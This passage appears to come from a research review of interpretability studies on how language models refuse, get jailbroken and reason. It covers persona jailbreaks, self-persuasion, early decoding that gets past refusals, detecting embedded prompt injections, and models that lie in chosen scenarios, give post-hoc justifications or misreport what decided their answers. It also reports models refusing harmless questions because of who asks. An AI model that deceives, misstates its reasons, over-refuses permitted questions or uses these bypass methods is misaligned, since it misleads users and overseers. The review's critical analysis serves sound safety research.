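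This is good evidence that self-persuasion changed the model's hidden states, but weaker evidence that the fall in perceived harmfulness caused the harmful answers. Adding the harmfulness direction back after a self-persuading sentence produced more refusals, and stronger additions had a larger effect. But a strong enough addition might produce a refusal whatever had caused the compliance. After Yong and Bach added some safety training, self-persuasion alone was not enough to make the model comply, since about 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained self-persuasion.

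The study does not support the urgency account. It used no hostile prompts, and the usual excuses concerned harmless intentions or fictional settings, which are very different from an aggressive user in a crisis. It does support the broader idea that words in a model's context can change how the model represents a request, and that this change can accompany compliance. One way this could happen is through the model's inferences about who is asking, which researchers have studied more directly.

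### A persona that jailbreaks activate

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a different change, which a team at OpenAI found while studying why training on bad advice in one narrow field can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The team used a sparse autoencoder to look for features of GPT-4o that became more active after such training. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of them active at once. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the models trained on bad advice.

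The feature also responded to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones, and had another model pick out the jailbreaks that ask the assistant to play a character free of its usual rules. The feature's highest activation on each prompt distinguished these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison group, so guessing would give 0.5.

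The second figure is evidence against any single explanation of jailbreaks. If they all worked by bringing out a toxic character, the feature should not separate persona jailbreaks so well from the rest. The SelfIE attack does not ask the model to play a character, so there is little reason to expect this feature to explain it. Wang and colleagues' results are not about urgency either, but they show that one family of jailbreaks comes with a recognizable internal change. To show that this change makes those jailbreaks succeed, a researcher would have to suppress the feature during an attack and count the refusals.

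### Trained decoders and hidden instructions

The SelfIE demonstration concerned a jailbreak, but researchers have since tried trained decoders on prompt injection in the current sense. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decoders' descriptions reveal the hidden instructions.

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models trained together, one to turn a hidden state into a short paragraph and the other to rebuild the hidden state from that paragraph. Torrielli and colleagues applied published autoencoders for four open models to every token of 800 test prompts per model. In each prompt, the user's message contained ordinary data, such as a film review, with an attacker's instruction embedded in it. Another language model read each paragraph in isolation and judged whether it indicated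 an embedded instruction.

| Inspected model | Flagged inside the attacker's text | Flagged elsewhere in the user's message | Flagged in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3% | 1.6% | 47.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.3% | 1.7% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.4% | 0.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |

Within the user's message, the descriptions locate the attack well. An auditor needs only one good description per attack, so a rate of 22 to 34% per token can be enough. But the last column shows a serious problem for automatic detection. The judge flagged tokens in the system message, which contains the developer's legitimate instructions, more often than the attacker's tokens. A flag therefore means little unless the auditor knows which part of the prompt the description came from.

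Descriptions that explicitly named an injected or overriding instruction were far rarer, with between 5 and 181 among more than 100,000 tokens per model, nearly all in the right place. Attacks that openly told the model to disregard its earlier instructions were among the easiest to find, while those that only added a new task were among the hardest. This is a problem for auditors because an attacker can avoid openly telling the model to disregard its instructions.

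On Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks written by players of an online game, the method did not separate successful attacks from failed ones in the expected direction. The judge had to decide whether the model was following an instruction from its input, and its answer was yes for 68 to 86% of all tokens. The game's prompts include an instruction to guard an access code, so following that legitimate instruction could also produce a yes. This suggests that the judge's question can matter as much as the decoder.

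These detection rates also don't explain why an attack succeeds. The prompts with embedded instructions came without replies, so the model might have ignored some of the flagged instructions. The prompts were also short, at around 140 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues leave to future work longer agent transcripts, which record models carrying out tasks over many steps. As a warning, they cite Bowkis and Africa (2026), who used these autoencoders to look for cheating in agent transcripts and found that descriptions taken at generic positions mostly described the format of the surrounding text.

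## What a refusing model holds in its earlier layers, and how it judges the user

The SelfIE demonstrations left it unclear whether a refusing model's hidden states contain an answer, and whether the model's view of the user affects its decision to refuse. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) examined both questions. The team came mostly from Google, and its lead author had also led the work on Patchscopes. They worked mainly with Llama 2 13B Chat, a 40-layer model that is a smaller relative of the one in the SelfIE paper. They generated replies from the model's earlier layers in one experiment and had the model describe what the user wanted in another.

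### The queries and the scoring

The researchers started with AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests. The models refused all of them in their original blunt form, which left nothing to compare, so the researchers had a Google model reword the requests to make them less obvious. They set 100 aside for testing, and Llama 2 responded to 39 of these without intervention. But the rewording had made about a tenth of the requests harmless. If Llama 2 responded to all of the harmless ones, they account for about a quarter of its 39 responses.

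The model that reworded the queries also judged the replies. It counted a reply as a response if the reply started to answer or showed willingness to answer. "Sure, here is a guide" would count even if nothing useful followed, so the response rate may be well above the rate at which the tested model gave harmful information.

To check this judge, the researchers compared it with human raters using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement:

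α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected from random labelling. After the researchers dropped replies labelled uninformative, the human raters reached 0.415, so they disagreed about 59% as often as chance would predict. Adding the automatic judge lowered alpha to 0.378. The judge was therefore nearly as consistent with the people as they were with each other, but agreement was too low for differences of a few percentage points to be meaningful. The human ratings also came from a separate experiment with the original blunt requests, so they did not test the judge on the reworded ones.

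### Replies from an earlier layer

In early decoding, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt, so the reply started from an earlier layer instead of the final one.

The best single layer was layer 25, with a response rate of 0.40, just above the ordinary model's 0.39. When they counted a query as a success if it got a response at any layer above 13, the rate rose to 0.55. They concluded that different layers block different requests, and that harmful information is often still present in earlier layers when the model writes a safe reply.

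The procedure gives a reason to doubt the second conclusion. The researchers define early decoding so that only the first token of the reply comes from the earlier layer, and the model generates the rest with all its layers. Llama 2's refusals tend to open with set phrases such as "I cannot", and a different first token may be enough to prevent a refusal. Early decoding would then work like the prefill attack described earlier, and the harmful text would come from the full model. One sample reply in the instructions to human raters opens with the stray fragment "tery." and continues with a numbered plan. The fragment contains no harmful information, so if that reply is typical, the full model produced all the harmful content.

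A researcher could test this by starting replies with random tokens. If the response rate rose as much as it does with early decoding, there would be no reason to think the content came from the earlier layers.

### Thirteen attempts against one

The figure of 0.55 has another problem. The researchers tried every second layer, so there were 13 layers above layer 13 and each query had 13 chances to succeed. The baseline of 0.39 gave each query one chance. For a query that gets a response with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one response is

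1 − (1 − p)¹³

which is 75% when p is only 10%. A modest number of borderline queries can therefore raise the pooled rate a good deal. The invented example below assumes that the choice of layer makes no difference at all.

| Type of query | Number | Chance per attempt | Expected responses, 1 attempt | Expected responses, 13 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 38 | 100% | 38 | 38 |
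| Borderline | 23 | 10% | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| Always refused | 39 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 40.3 | 55.2 |

These numbers reproduce both published results, 0.40 and 0.55, even if the earlier layers hold no harmful information and no layer blocks particular requests. This doesn't prove that's what happened, but it shows that 0.55 should be compared with a baseline that gets as many attempts, such as 13 replies sampled from the unaltered model. Thirteen replies with random first tokens would be a better baseline, because they would disturb the model in a similar way.

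Repeated attempts don't always inflate the result. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues changed the model's estimate of the user, pooling across layers gave rates only 4% higher on average than the best layer did. However, their intervention let the model generate the first token, and replacing that token may make replies far more erratic.

As a control, the study included a user who prefers coffee to tea, a trait with no bearing on harmful requests. The result suggests that pooled rates are easy to raise.

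| Condition | Attempts per query | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 39% |
| Early decoding at layer 25 | 1 | 40% |
| Early decoding at any layer above 13 | 13 | 55% |
| The same, with the coffee estimate raised or lowered | 13 | 70% or 77% |
| The same, with the most effective change to the user estimate | 13 | 79% |

Changing an irrelevant trait produced almost as large an increase as the most effective change in the study, so some of the increase must come from disturbing the model at all, regardless of which trait is changed.

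The paper also claims that when the model refuses, early decoding can recover harmful information "most of the time". The pooled rate does not show this, because it covers all 100 queries, including those that the model answers anyway. If early decoding still got responses to the 39 queries that the model originally answered, it got responses to 16 of the 61 that the model had refused, or about a quarter.

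### What human raters made of early-layer text

In an appendix, the researchers report an earlier study with human raters, using Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B. They gave both models the original AdvBench requests, with an instruction to be helpful and not harmful, and kept the requests each model refused: 169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna. They then took the first token of the reply from each of layers 1 to 5 and asked three people to label each reply as safe, harmful or not informative.

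The raters judged early-layer replies harmful more often than ordinary ones, especially for Vicuna. They also judged them uninformative more often, because the text was less fluent. Agreement on the three labels was low, with an alpha of 0.324.

Almost any disturbance would have increased the rate of harm, because the ordinary replies started close to the lowest possible rate. The researchers had kept a request only if its ordinary reply contained a refusal phrase and most raters had labelled that reply safe. A comparison with other disturbances, such as random first tokens, would have been more informative than one with the ordinary replies.

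Layers 1 to 5 are also unlikely to contain a prepared answer. In the Patchscopes experiment on Diana, Princess of Wales, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that Vicuna 13B first identified her at layer 6. They also warned that methods that convert hidden states directly into words are much less accurate in early layers. If a model has barely identified a named person by layer 5, it has probably not composed instructions for a crime by then. The raters most likely saw text that the whole model generated after a strange first token.

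### Other ways to look behind a refusal

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the matched comparison that early decoding lacked. It uses pairs of Qwen1.5 models in three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received training on 1,000 harmful examples and then safety training, while the other received only the safety training. Both then refused nearly all the requests in a standard test.

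The researchers took hidden states from several points in the models' replies and converted each into a list of its 20 most likely words. Another language model sorted the words without information about which model they came from. The main count included only harmful goals and means, such as "phishing" for a request that involved deception. Words that only identified a danger or belonged to safety advice went into separate counts, so this measure distinguishes recognition of danger from harmful content better than SelfIE's keyword grid does.

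The models with a harmful past had slightly more of these words at all three sizes. The difference was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. It was close to zero at the first layer and strongest in the intermediate and later layers. Yang and colleagues got these results by passing each hidden state through a map that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. When they used the logit lens instead, as in early decoding, the difference shrank at every size and disappeared in the smallest model.

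This suggests that early decoding is a poor way to find harmful content, and that early layers are a poor place to look for it. But each model's hidden states came from its own reply, which weakens the measure. If the models with a harmful past named the crime more often as they refused, the same words would turn up in their hidden states. Giving both models identical refusals to read would remove this difference.

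There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a model can represent a request as harmful before its layers have settled how it will respond. *SafeDepth* (2026) tested models that skip some of their layers. A probe at layer 16 clearly identified harmful prompts, yet a change to one later layer could still reverse the outcome. Six combinations of prompt and layer went from a safe refusal to a harmful answer, counting only cases where two evaluators agreed. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also hypothesizes that refusal happens in two stages, based on the late layers of Qwen and Llama models. These results fit the Google team's view that safeguards act late, but a model can represent a request as harmful without having prepared an answer to it.

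### What the model says the user wants

In the second experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues changed the model's internal estimate of the user, such as how selfish the user was. Raising the estimated selfishness cut the response rate from 39% to 23%, and lowering it increased the rate to 53%. Users who described themselves favourably gained much less. Only one of four such descriptions significantly raised the response rate, and the researchers speculate that the model discounts what people say in their own favour.

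They then used SelfIE's settings to find out how the model interpreted the requests. They inserted hidden states from the altered runs into inspection prompts whose replies began with phrases such as "Sure, I'll explain the motivation for the request". With the less selfish estimate, the model described innocent motives. It described a user who had asked for misinformation about a current event as wanting to present a "fictional study" as a thought experiment, and one who had asked how to make a loud noise with household items as wanting a relaxing do-it-yourself project. They found that the model was more likely to describe nefarious motives with the more selfish estimate.

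The words "They are likely to", which contain no request, produced a similar contrast. With the more selfish estimate, the description was a warning that "they" would try to sell something or ask for personal information, while with the less selfish one, "they" would ask for consent and keep such information confidential.

The passages look less convincing when we compare them with the queries. One user asked how to sell products similar to popular brands without infringing any trademarks. The model described a user who wanted to avoid plagiarism and respect intellectual property, which is close to the query itself. With the more selfish estimate, the description was a refusal that warned against hate speech, which was not in the query. In another example, the supposedly considerate "they" asked for permission to access files and connect to the internet, which sounds more like an app than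 a user.

Another problem is that, for these passages, the researchers copied the hidden states from the same layer at which they had changed the estimate, before later layers of the original run could act on the change. The describing run therefore received the researchers' own alteration along with the query. A vector altered to represent an unselfish user would probably produce a kind description, even if the original run would never have drawn any conclusion about the user's motives. Reading hidden states from later layers would be a better test.

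### Comparing "good" with "bad"

The researchers followed up the passages with a measurement. They gave the model an inspection prompt that ended in "The user's motives for asking this question are" and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. Their score was

score = [P′(good) − P′(bad)] / [P′(good) + P′(bad)] − [P(good) − P(bad)] / [P(good) + P(bad)]

where P′ is the probability with the changed estimate of the user and P the probability without the change. Suppose the change moves "good" from 0.03 to 0.06 and "bad" from 0.05 to 0.02. The first fraction is then 0.5 and the second −0.25, which gives a score of 0.75. A positive score means that the change shifted the balance towards good motives.

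The model favoured "good" more with the less selfish estimate than with the more selfish one. This is stronger evidence than the passages because the researchers fixed the two words in advance, so they could not pick the most striking descriptions afterwards. Subtracting the second fraction also removes any general preference the model has for "good" with this prompt. Either word could follow the opening, whereas a request to explain the user's motivation encourages the model to make up a story.

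The score depends only on how likely the two words are relative to each other. It would be the same if both were a hundred times less likely, even though the model would then hardly ever write either. The researchers therefore also compared the two words' ranks among all possible next tokens, and the result supported the same conclusion.

The intervention may have made "good" more likely and separately weakened refusal, so these results don't show that a kinder view of the user's motives caused the model to answer. This is a real possibility because the direction for a selfish user had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the direction for refusal, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Some of that similarity came from the form of the material used to find the directions, but making the user seem less selfish may still have pushed the model away from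 refusal directly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since intervening on refusal itself raised the response rate only to 42%.

The experiment's data could provide a first test. If perceived motive matters, the queries that the model switched from refusing to answering should be those for which "good" gained the most. A stronger test would change the model's estimate of the user while holding the perceived motive at its original value. If the model still answered more often, a change in perceived motive would not be needed to explain the effect.

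### A later test of perceived intent

In the closest later work, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly changed the intent that a model perceived in its user. They learned a compact representation of what the model infers about the user, which they could both read and change. They tested refusal on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the harmful requests the same throughout.

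| Change to the inferred user | Refusal rate | Specificity of answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.86 |
| Intent, from adversarial to benign | 62% | 3.30 |
| Gender | 87% | 2.06 |
| Random changes of the same size | 87% | 2.66 |

Changing intent lowered refusal by 36 points, while irrelevant changes lowered it by 11, so about 25 points of the drop are specific to intent or something closely related to it. The rise in specificity suggests that the model gave more substantial answers and didn't merely express willingness. The model still refused 62% of requests, which fits Holmov and colleagues' conclusion that inferred intent influences refusal but does not determine it alone.

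The researchers could not completely isolate the user's intent. Changes from adversarial to benign intent, from distrust to trust in AI, from low to high tolerance of its errors, and from a hostile to a conversational manner all pointed in almost the same direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. Intervening on one will therefore affect the others, and the model may respond more to a general impression that the user is friendly than to a judgement about their motives.

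The inferred intent also predicted refusal with 88% accuracy across 390 prompts. This is weaker evidence than the intervention, because a more dangerous request could cause both the inference of worse intent and the refusal.

They also trained probes on conversations in which users stated facts about themselves, then tested the probes on natural conversations. For Llama 3.1, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.43. Guessing would score about 0.34. The 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues also based its user estimates on explicit statements, so it may have changed something other than the model's internal representation of the user in ordinary conversations.

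### Other models and users

Ghandeharioun and colleagues say they worked mostly with one model and with harmful queries they had deliberately made indirect. They expect the findings to hold more widely, but they leave it to future work to test this and to examine how their interventions affect the model's general abilities.

The preliminary results with Gemma 7B, a Google model, were mixed. Making the model treat the user as more or less selfish gave response rates of 59% and 61%, so the trait with the largest effect in Llama 2 made almost no difference. For the coffee drinker, the two directions gave 78% and 58%, a larger gap than for a law-abiding user. Gemma responded more often when it treated the user as more power-seeking, the opposite of the result in Llama 2. These rates also pooled attempts across layers, which makes them hard to interpret.

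Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment exactly on models from 2025 or 2026. Holmov and colleagues read and changed beliefs about users in two newer models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, but they tested refusal only in Llama 3.1, a 2024 model.

Behavioural studies show that the user's apparent identity can still affect whether a model answers, even when the question is harmless. A separate paper with a similar title, *Who's Asking?* (2025), gave models factual questions with descriptions of the person asking. In 868 cases, a model answered a question without the description but responded that it didn't know the answer when the description was included. One model declined a question about Parkinson's disease from a user described as a retiree because it treated the question as a request for medical advice.

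In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 borderline requests from 280 different identities. The model refused famous people in AI about as often, on average, as ordinary users, but its suspicion varied from person to person. It was 7.3 percentage points less likely to be suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender. A full repeat with GLM-5.2 found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals.

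Claude's written reasoning would rarely have revealed the effect. A judge found that the model explicitly mentioned recognizing the user in 0.84% of 14,066 trials on several tasks with Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6. Hidden states might show more, but Zhong and colleagues did not read any, so we don't know whether Claude formed a different view of these users' motives or reacted to their names in some other way.

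## Reasons behind moral choices and deception

Chen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 70B Chat the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to the tracks, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track with one person. When prompted for a one-word reply, the model answered "Yes". When prompted for one word and a reason, it answered "No" and gave the reason that pulling the lever would be an active decision to divert the trolley.

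That explanation can't account for the "Yes", since it defends the opposite answer. Asking for the reason afterwards wouldn't help much either, because the model could make up a justification for the answer it had already given. This is a good use for the technique because hidden states avoid both problems. They come from the run that produced the "Yes", and copying them leaves that run unchanged.

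One description, from layer 75, was that a lot of people would answer "yes" without hesitation. Chen and colleagues suggest from this that the model might have been conforming to majority opinion. But they also print two descriptions from layer 76 that point to a different reason, which is that the model may have answered "Yes" because five lives are more than one. One was about sacrificing one person to save others, and the other was the saying that the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few.

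The description about the majority came from the question mark after "Do you pull the lever". The two prompts appear to be identical up to that point, and only the instruction after it differs. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the hidden state at the question mark was the same in both runs. Any information it held about majority opinion therefore can't by itself explain why the answers differed. The descriptions about saving the many came from the tokens that close the user's turn, after the model had read the instruction. They are more likely to explain the "Yes", but they can't be compared with the other run, which has no descriptions from those tokens.

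The describing run may also have supplied the majority's opinion. Discussions of the trolley problem often mention that most people would pull the lever, and Llama 2 has probably learned this. It might have generated that opinion even if the vector contained only the dilemma.

### One hundred deceptions

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues analyse 100 scenarios in which the model chose to deceive. The one they print gives the model secret information that the market is about to fluctuate. Revealing this could cause panic and personal financial loss. A friend asks whether the model expects any major changes. The prompt requires a one-word answer, so the model can do little other than disclose the secret or lie, and it answers "No."

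The layer 12 description expresses worry about financial loss, and the layer 25 description expresses discomfort about keeping a secret. At layer 38 the description is of someone resolving to keep quiet to avoid a panic, and at layer 69 it says lying is justifiable if it protects people from harm. In this order, the descriptions look like someone talking themselves into a lie, but the resolve to keep quiet more likely came from the describing run. The layer 38 description belongs to the word "cause" in "Revealing it could cause market panic", and at that word the model had not yet read "panic" or any mention of the friend. It may have anticipated the next word, but it can hardly have decided how to answer a question it had not reached.

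To look for a pattern across all 100 scenarios, the researchers compared the descriptions with seven categories:

- User faces a difficult situation
- User is in distress
- I understand it is difficult
- Ethical consideration
- Priorities
- Weighing benefits
- It is acceptable to lie

They used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when sentences have similar meanings. For each category they kept the 100 most similar descriptions, then plotted how often the category occurred at each layer. They see "a clear progressive reasoning pattern" from the lower to the higher layers.

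Every category gets 100 matches under this design, whatever the descriptions contain. If the researchers described every hidden state of prompts about 50 tokens long, they had 100 × 50 × 80 = 400,000 descriptions and kept one in 4,000 for each category. Even if none of the 400,000 were about lying, the closest 100 would still appear in the plot under "It is acceptable to lie". Many of them could also come from the same scenario, because neighbouring layers often produce similar descriptions. It would be better to set a minimum similarity, check it against human judgement, and count the scenarios that meet it at each layer.

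The paper reports no comparison with scenarios in which the model was honest. The description "User faces a difficult situation" would fit almost any dilemma, and a model that decides to tell the truth may also weigh benefits. A description can even mention lying when there is no lie. In another of the paper's examples, a coworker asks whether the user has heard who will lead a new project, and one description is of somebody who doesn't want to lie, but the prompt never establishes that the user knows the answer.

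Layers might also differ in the same way for every prompt. In the Patchscopes example of Diana, Princess of Wales, descriptions from early layers fitted only the nearest word, while those from later layers covered the whole phrase. Descriptions of a dilemma could likewise move from concrete circumstances to general principles, whether or not the model then lied. A researcher could test this by running each scenario in two versions, one that leads to a lie and one that leads to an honest answer, and comparing the plots.

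If each of the seven categories is most frequent at a different layer, one of their 5,040 (7!) possible orders will always produce a perfect progression. The pattern is therefore much stronger evidence if the researchers fixed the order before they saw the results, but they do not report whether they did.

### Represented, weighed and decisive

A better-designed plot could show that a consideration is represented, meaning that it can be decoded from the hidden states. A consideration is weighed if changing it alone changes the probability of an answer. It is decisive if the model would have answered differently without it. These categories correspond to the earlier distinction between information that can be decoded, information that the model uses and the cause of an answer.

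Suppose that three considerations in the trolley problem simply add up:

log [P(Yes) / P(No)] = lives saved + majority opinion + reluctance to act

The table uses invented values of 2.0 for the lives saved, 0.4 for majority opinion and −1.2 for reluctance to act.

| Consideration removed | Sum | Probability of "Yes" | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 77% | Yes |
| Majority opinion | 0.8 | 69% | Yes |
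| Lives saved | −0.8 | 31% | No |
| Reluctance to act | 2.4 | 92% | Yes |

All three considerations carry weight here, but only the number of lives determines the answer. A description that mentions the majority would be correct but would not explain the answer. Real models may not simply add considerations together, and one consideration may matter only when another is present.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected moral content at nearly every layer of a model. If moral content is that widespread, finding it in a particular hidden state reveals little about the model's choice.

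*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also separates what is active in a model from what affects its answer. The researchers gave the model 54 moral prompts, 31 of them variants of the trolley problem, and examined the neurons listed by Transluce, a platform that uses AI to describe what each neuron responds to. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, a similar share for every type of prompt. The highest-ranked of these neurons typically came third on the list for the trolley variants and ninth for the other prompts.

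Dasdan and colleagues warn that neither figure measures influence. A few neurons could account for much of the moral reasoning, and a highly ranked neuron could contribute nothing to the answer. Some prominent descriptions only reflected the setting of the prompt, such as the lever. The researchers did not intervene on the model, so their results concern what it represents and don't establish which representations influence or determine its answer.

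### Changing what the majority thinks

To test how majority opinion affects the trolley answer, a researcher could add a sentence to the prompt about a survey in which 90% of people would pull the lever, or one in which 90% would not. The rest of the prompt would stay the same, including the demand for a one-word answer. The researcher would record the probability of "Yes", since small shifts in it may not change the answer. The invented figures below illustrate the expected result.

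| Version of the prompt | If majority opinion is only represented | If it is weighed but not decisive | If it is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 90% would pull the lever | 77% | 83% | 96% |
| 90% would not | 77% | 66% | 12% |

In all three cases, the descriptions could mention what most people think, so Chen and colleagues' method would give the same result even though the model would be choosing in quite different ways.

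The survey result is limited evidence because the original prompt did not mention a survey. A model might defer to an opinion stated in the prompt even if it never consulted its own idea of what most people think. The researcher therefore also needs to intervene on the original run. They could estimate a direction for majority approval from questions on harmless subjects, such as which films are popular, and subtract it with the formula given earlier for removing information. If this lowers the probability of "Yes" more than subtracting a random direction of the same size does, the model was probably relying on majority opinion.

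In the standard dilemma, the popular choice also saves more people, so an intervention on one factor could affect the other. To separate the two factors, the researcher could put five people on the side track and one on the main track, and have the survey favour pulling the lever. If the model answers "Yes", majority opinion has outweighed the number of lives. If it answers "No", the researcher can vary the numbers to find out how many lives it takes to outweigh the survey.

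In a separate experiment about humans and aliens, Chen and colleagues changed a moral preference by editing the model, but they report no such edit for the trolley answer.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

Later research suggests that Llama 2's change of answer was not peculiar to one prompt. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size, age, gender, social status and fitness. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition and explained their decision afterwards in the other.

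Another language model classified the reasons as consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) or deontological (about duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally). Reasoning written before the decision generally contained more deontological than consequentialist reasons, while explanations written afterwards contained more consequentialist ones.

The decisions moved in the other direction. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved 79% of the extra lives they could have saved, and models that decided first saved 64%. Models that explained their decisions afterwards therefore appealed more to outcomes but did less to maximize the number of survivors. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the comparison of reasons also covers groups of equal size and outcomes other than the number of lives. But we would expect this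 pattern if some of the later explanations were justifications rather than records of how the model decided. Samway and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human labels only for reasoning written before the decision, so some of the shift in reasons may come from the judge.

The reasoning a model writes before answering can also justify a choice it has already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some tasks, a simple probe can decode the final answer from hidden states before the model has written any reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that some justified their choices with reasoning from a high stage of moral development, although the choices corresponded to a lower stage.

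Stated reasons are still often informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps other models predict its behaviour. About 15% of the explanations from two small models were so misleading that every predictor got the behaviour wrong, compared with about 7% for frontier models. In one example, four men would die if the model did nothing and four women would die if it acted. The model did nothing, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not intervening. If that was the real reason, it should also do nothing when the men and women are swapped. An explanation can sound principled but omit the consideration that decided the answer, in this case gender.

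### Reasons for refusing

These studies mostly compare what a model writes with how it behaves. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares stated reasons with hidden states. A model may refuse because a request is unsafe or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. The researchers estimated a direction d for each type of refusal and added it to the hidden states at one layer,

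h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. They did this on prompts that the models normally accept. Refusals increased a great deal in Llama, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma. The choice of direction also influenced which reason the model gave for refusing.

This is better evidence than a matching description, because the researchers knew what they had added and saw the stated reason change with it. But the added vector may have made certain words more likely without changing how the model assessed the request. The researchers also pushed the model towards refusal, so the result doesn't show whether the same directions produce ordinary refusals and the reasons given for them. To test that, they would have to remove each direction from a run in which the model refuses by itself. Similarly, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that strengthening directions for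 moral concerns changes models' outputs, but not how much those concerns contribute to moral judgements without intervention.

In reasoning models, the written reasoning can help cause the decision to refuse or comply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models and found that holding the reasoning fixed made this decision much less variable. In distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine the decision. The reasoning is therefore not always written after the decision. However, an opening sentence could lead to a refusal because similar sentences usually precede refusals in the training data, rather than because of its content.

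### Asking a model what would change its answer

An auditor who wants to know whether majority opinion decided a model's answer could also ask the model whether it would have answered differently if most people disagreed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) tested models on questions of this kind and calls the ability to answer them self-modeling. It established the right answers by running the models on the original and changed prompts, which covered mathematics, coding, safety and social bias.

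Because a model can score well by guessing, they measured

skill = score of the model's predictions − score of the best simple guess

where the simple guess is always the same for a given type of question. If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting no change gives a score of 0.95 but a skill of zero. The highest possible skill is 1. Across nine tasks, the best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 0.147.

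One of the failures shows how a model can confuse a prominent consideration with a decisive one. Claude Opus 4.7 had to calculate how many hours two people would need to finish a puzzle, but the prompt also included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five attempts. When Zeng and colleagues asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, it chose the instruction to give a smaller number. They then removed each part in turn.

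| Part removed | Attempts in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Size of the puzzle and speed of the two people | 1 of 5 |
| Requirement to answer in hours | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 0 of 5 |

The model had ignored the instruction it named as most important. In its written reasoning, the model treated the instruction as something that would lower the answer, so a description of its hidden states might well have mentioned the instruction too.

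Training can improve these predictions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had already trained models to describe the processes behind their decisions in restricted settings. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train three open models on a mixture of tasks. All three improved on datasets they had not trained on. But the improvement does not seem to depend on a model having special access to its own workings. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did, although another pair of models did show an advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

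This fits poorly with the hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) that models can learn to explain their own internal computations more accurately than other models can. It does not refute the hypothesis, because Zeng and colleagues tested predictions of behaviour, not descriptions of internal computations. They say users should treat trained self-reports as advisory and check them before acting on them, and they warn that an unreliable report can be worse than none. Checking the report on the trolley answer would mean running the dilemma with the survey reversed.

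## Editing the model where the descriptions point

Chen and colleagues tested some of their descriptions by changing the model. Suppose a hidden state after layer 6 is described as a belief that humans matter more than aliens. A researcher could change that layer so its output is described as a belief in equality. If the model then recommends treating both species alike, the state influenced the answer in the way its description implied. If the answer stays the same, the description may have been wrong, or the later layers may not have used that state.

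The removal and transplant tests described earlier alter a hidden state during one run. Chen and colleagues instead changed the weights of a single layer in Llama 2 70B Chat, which affects every later prompt. This let them make an edit on one prompt and test it on hundreds of others. But an edit to the weights can also have effects that nobody intended or measured.

### Supervised Control

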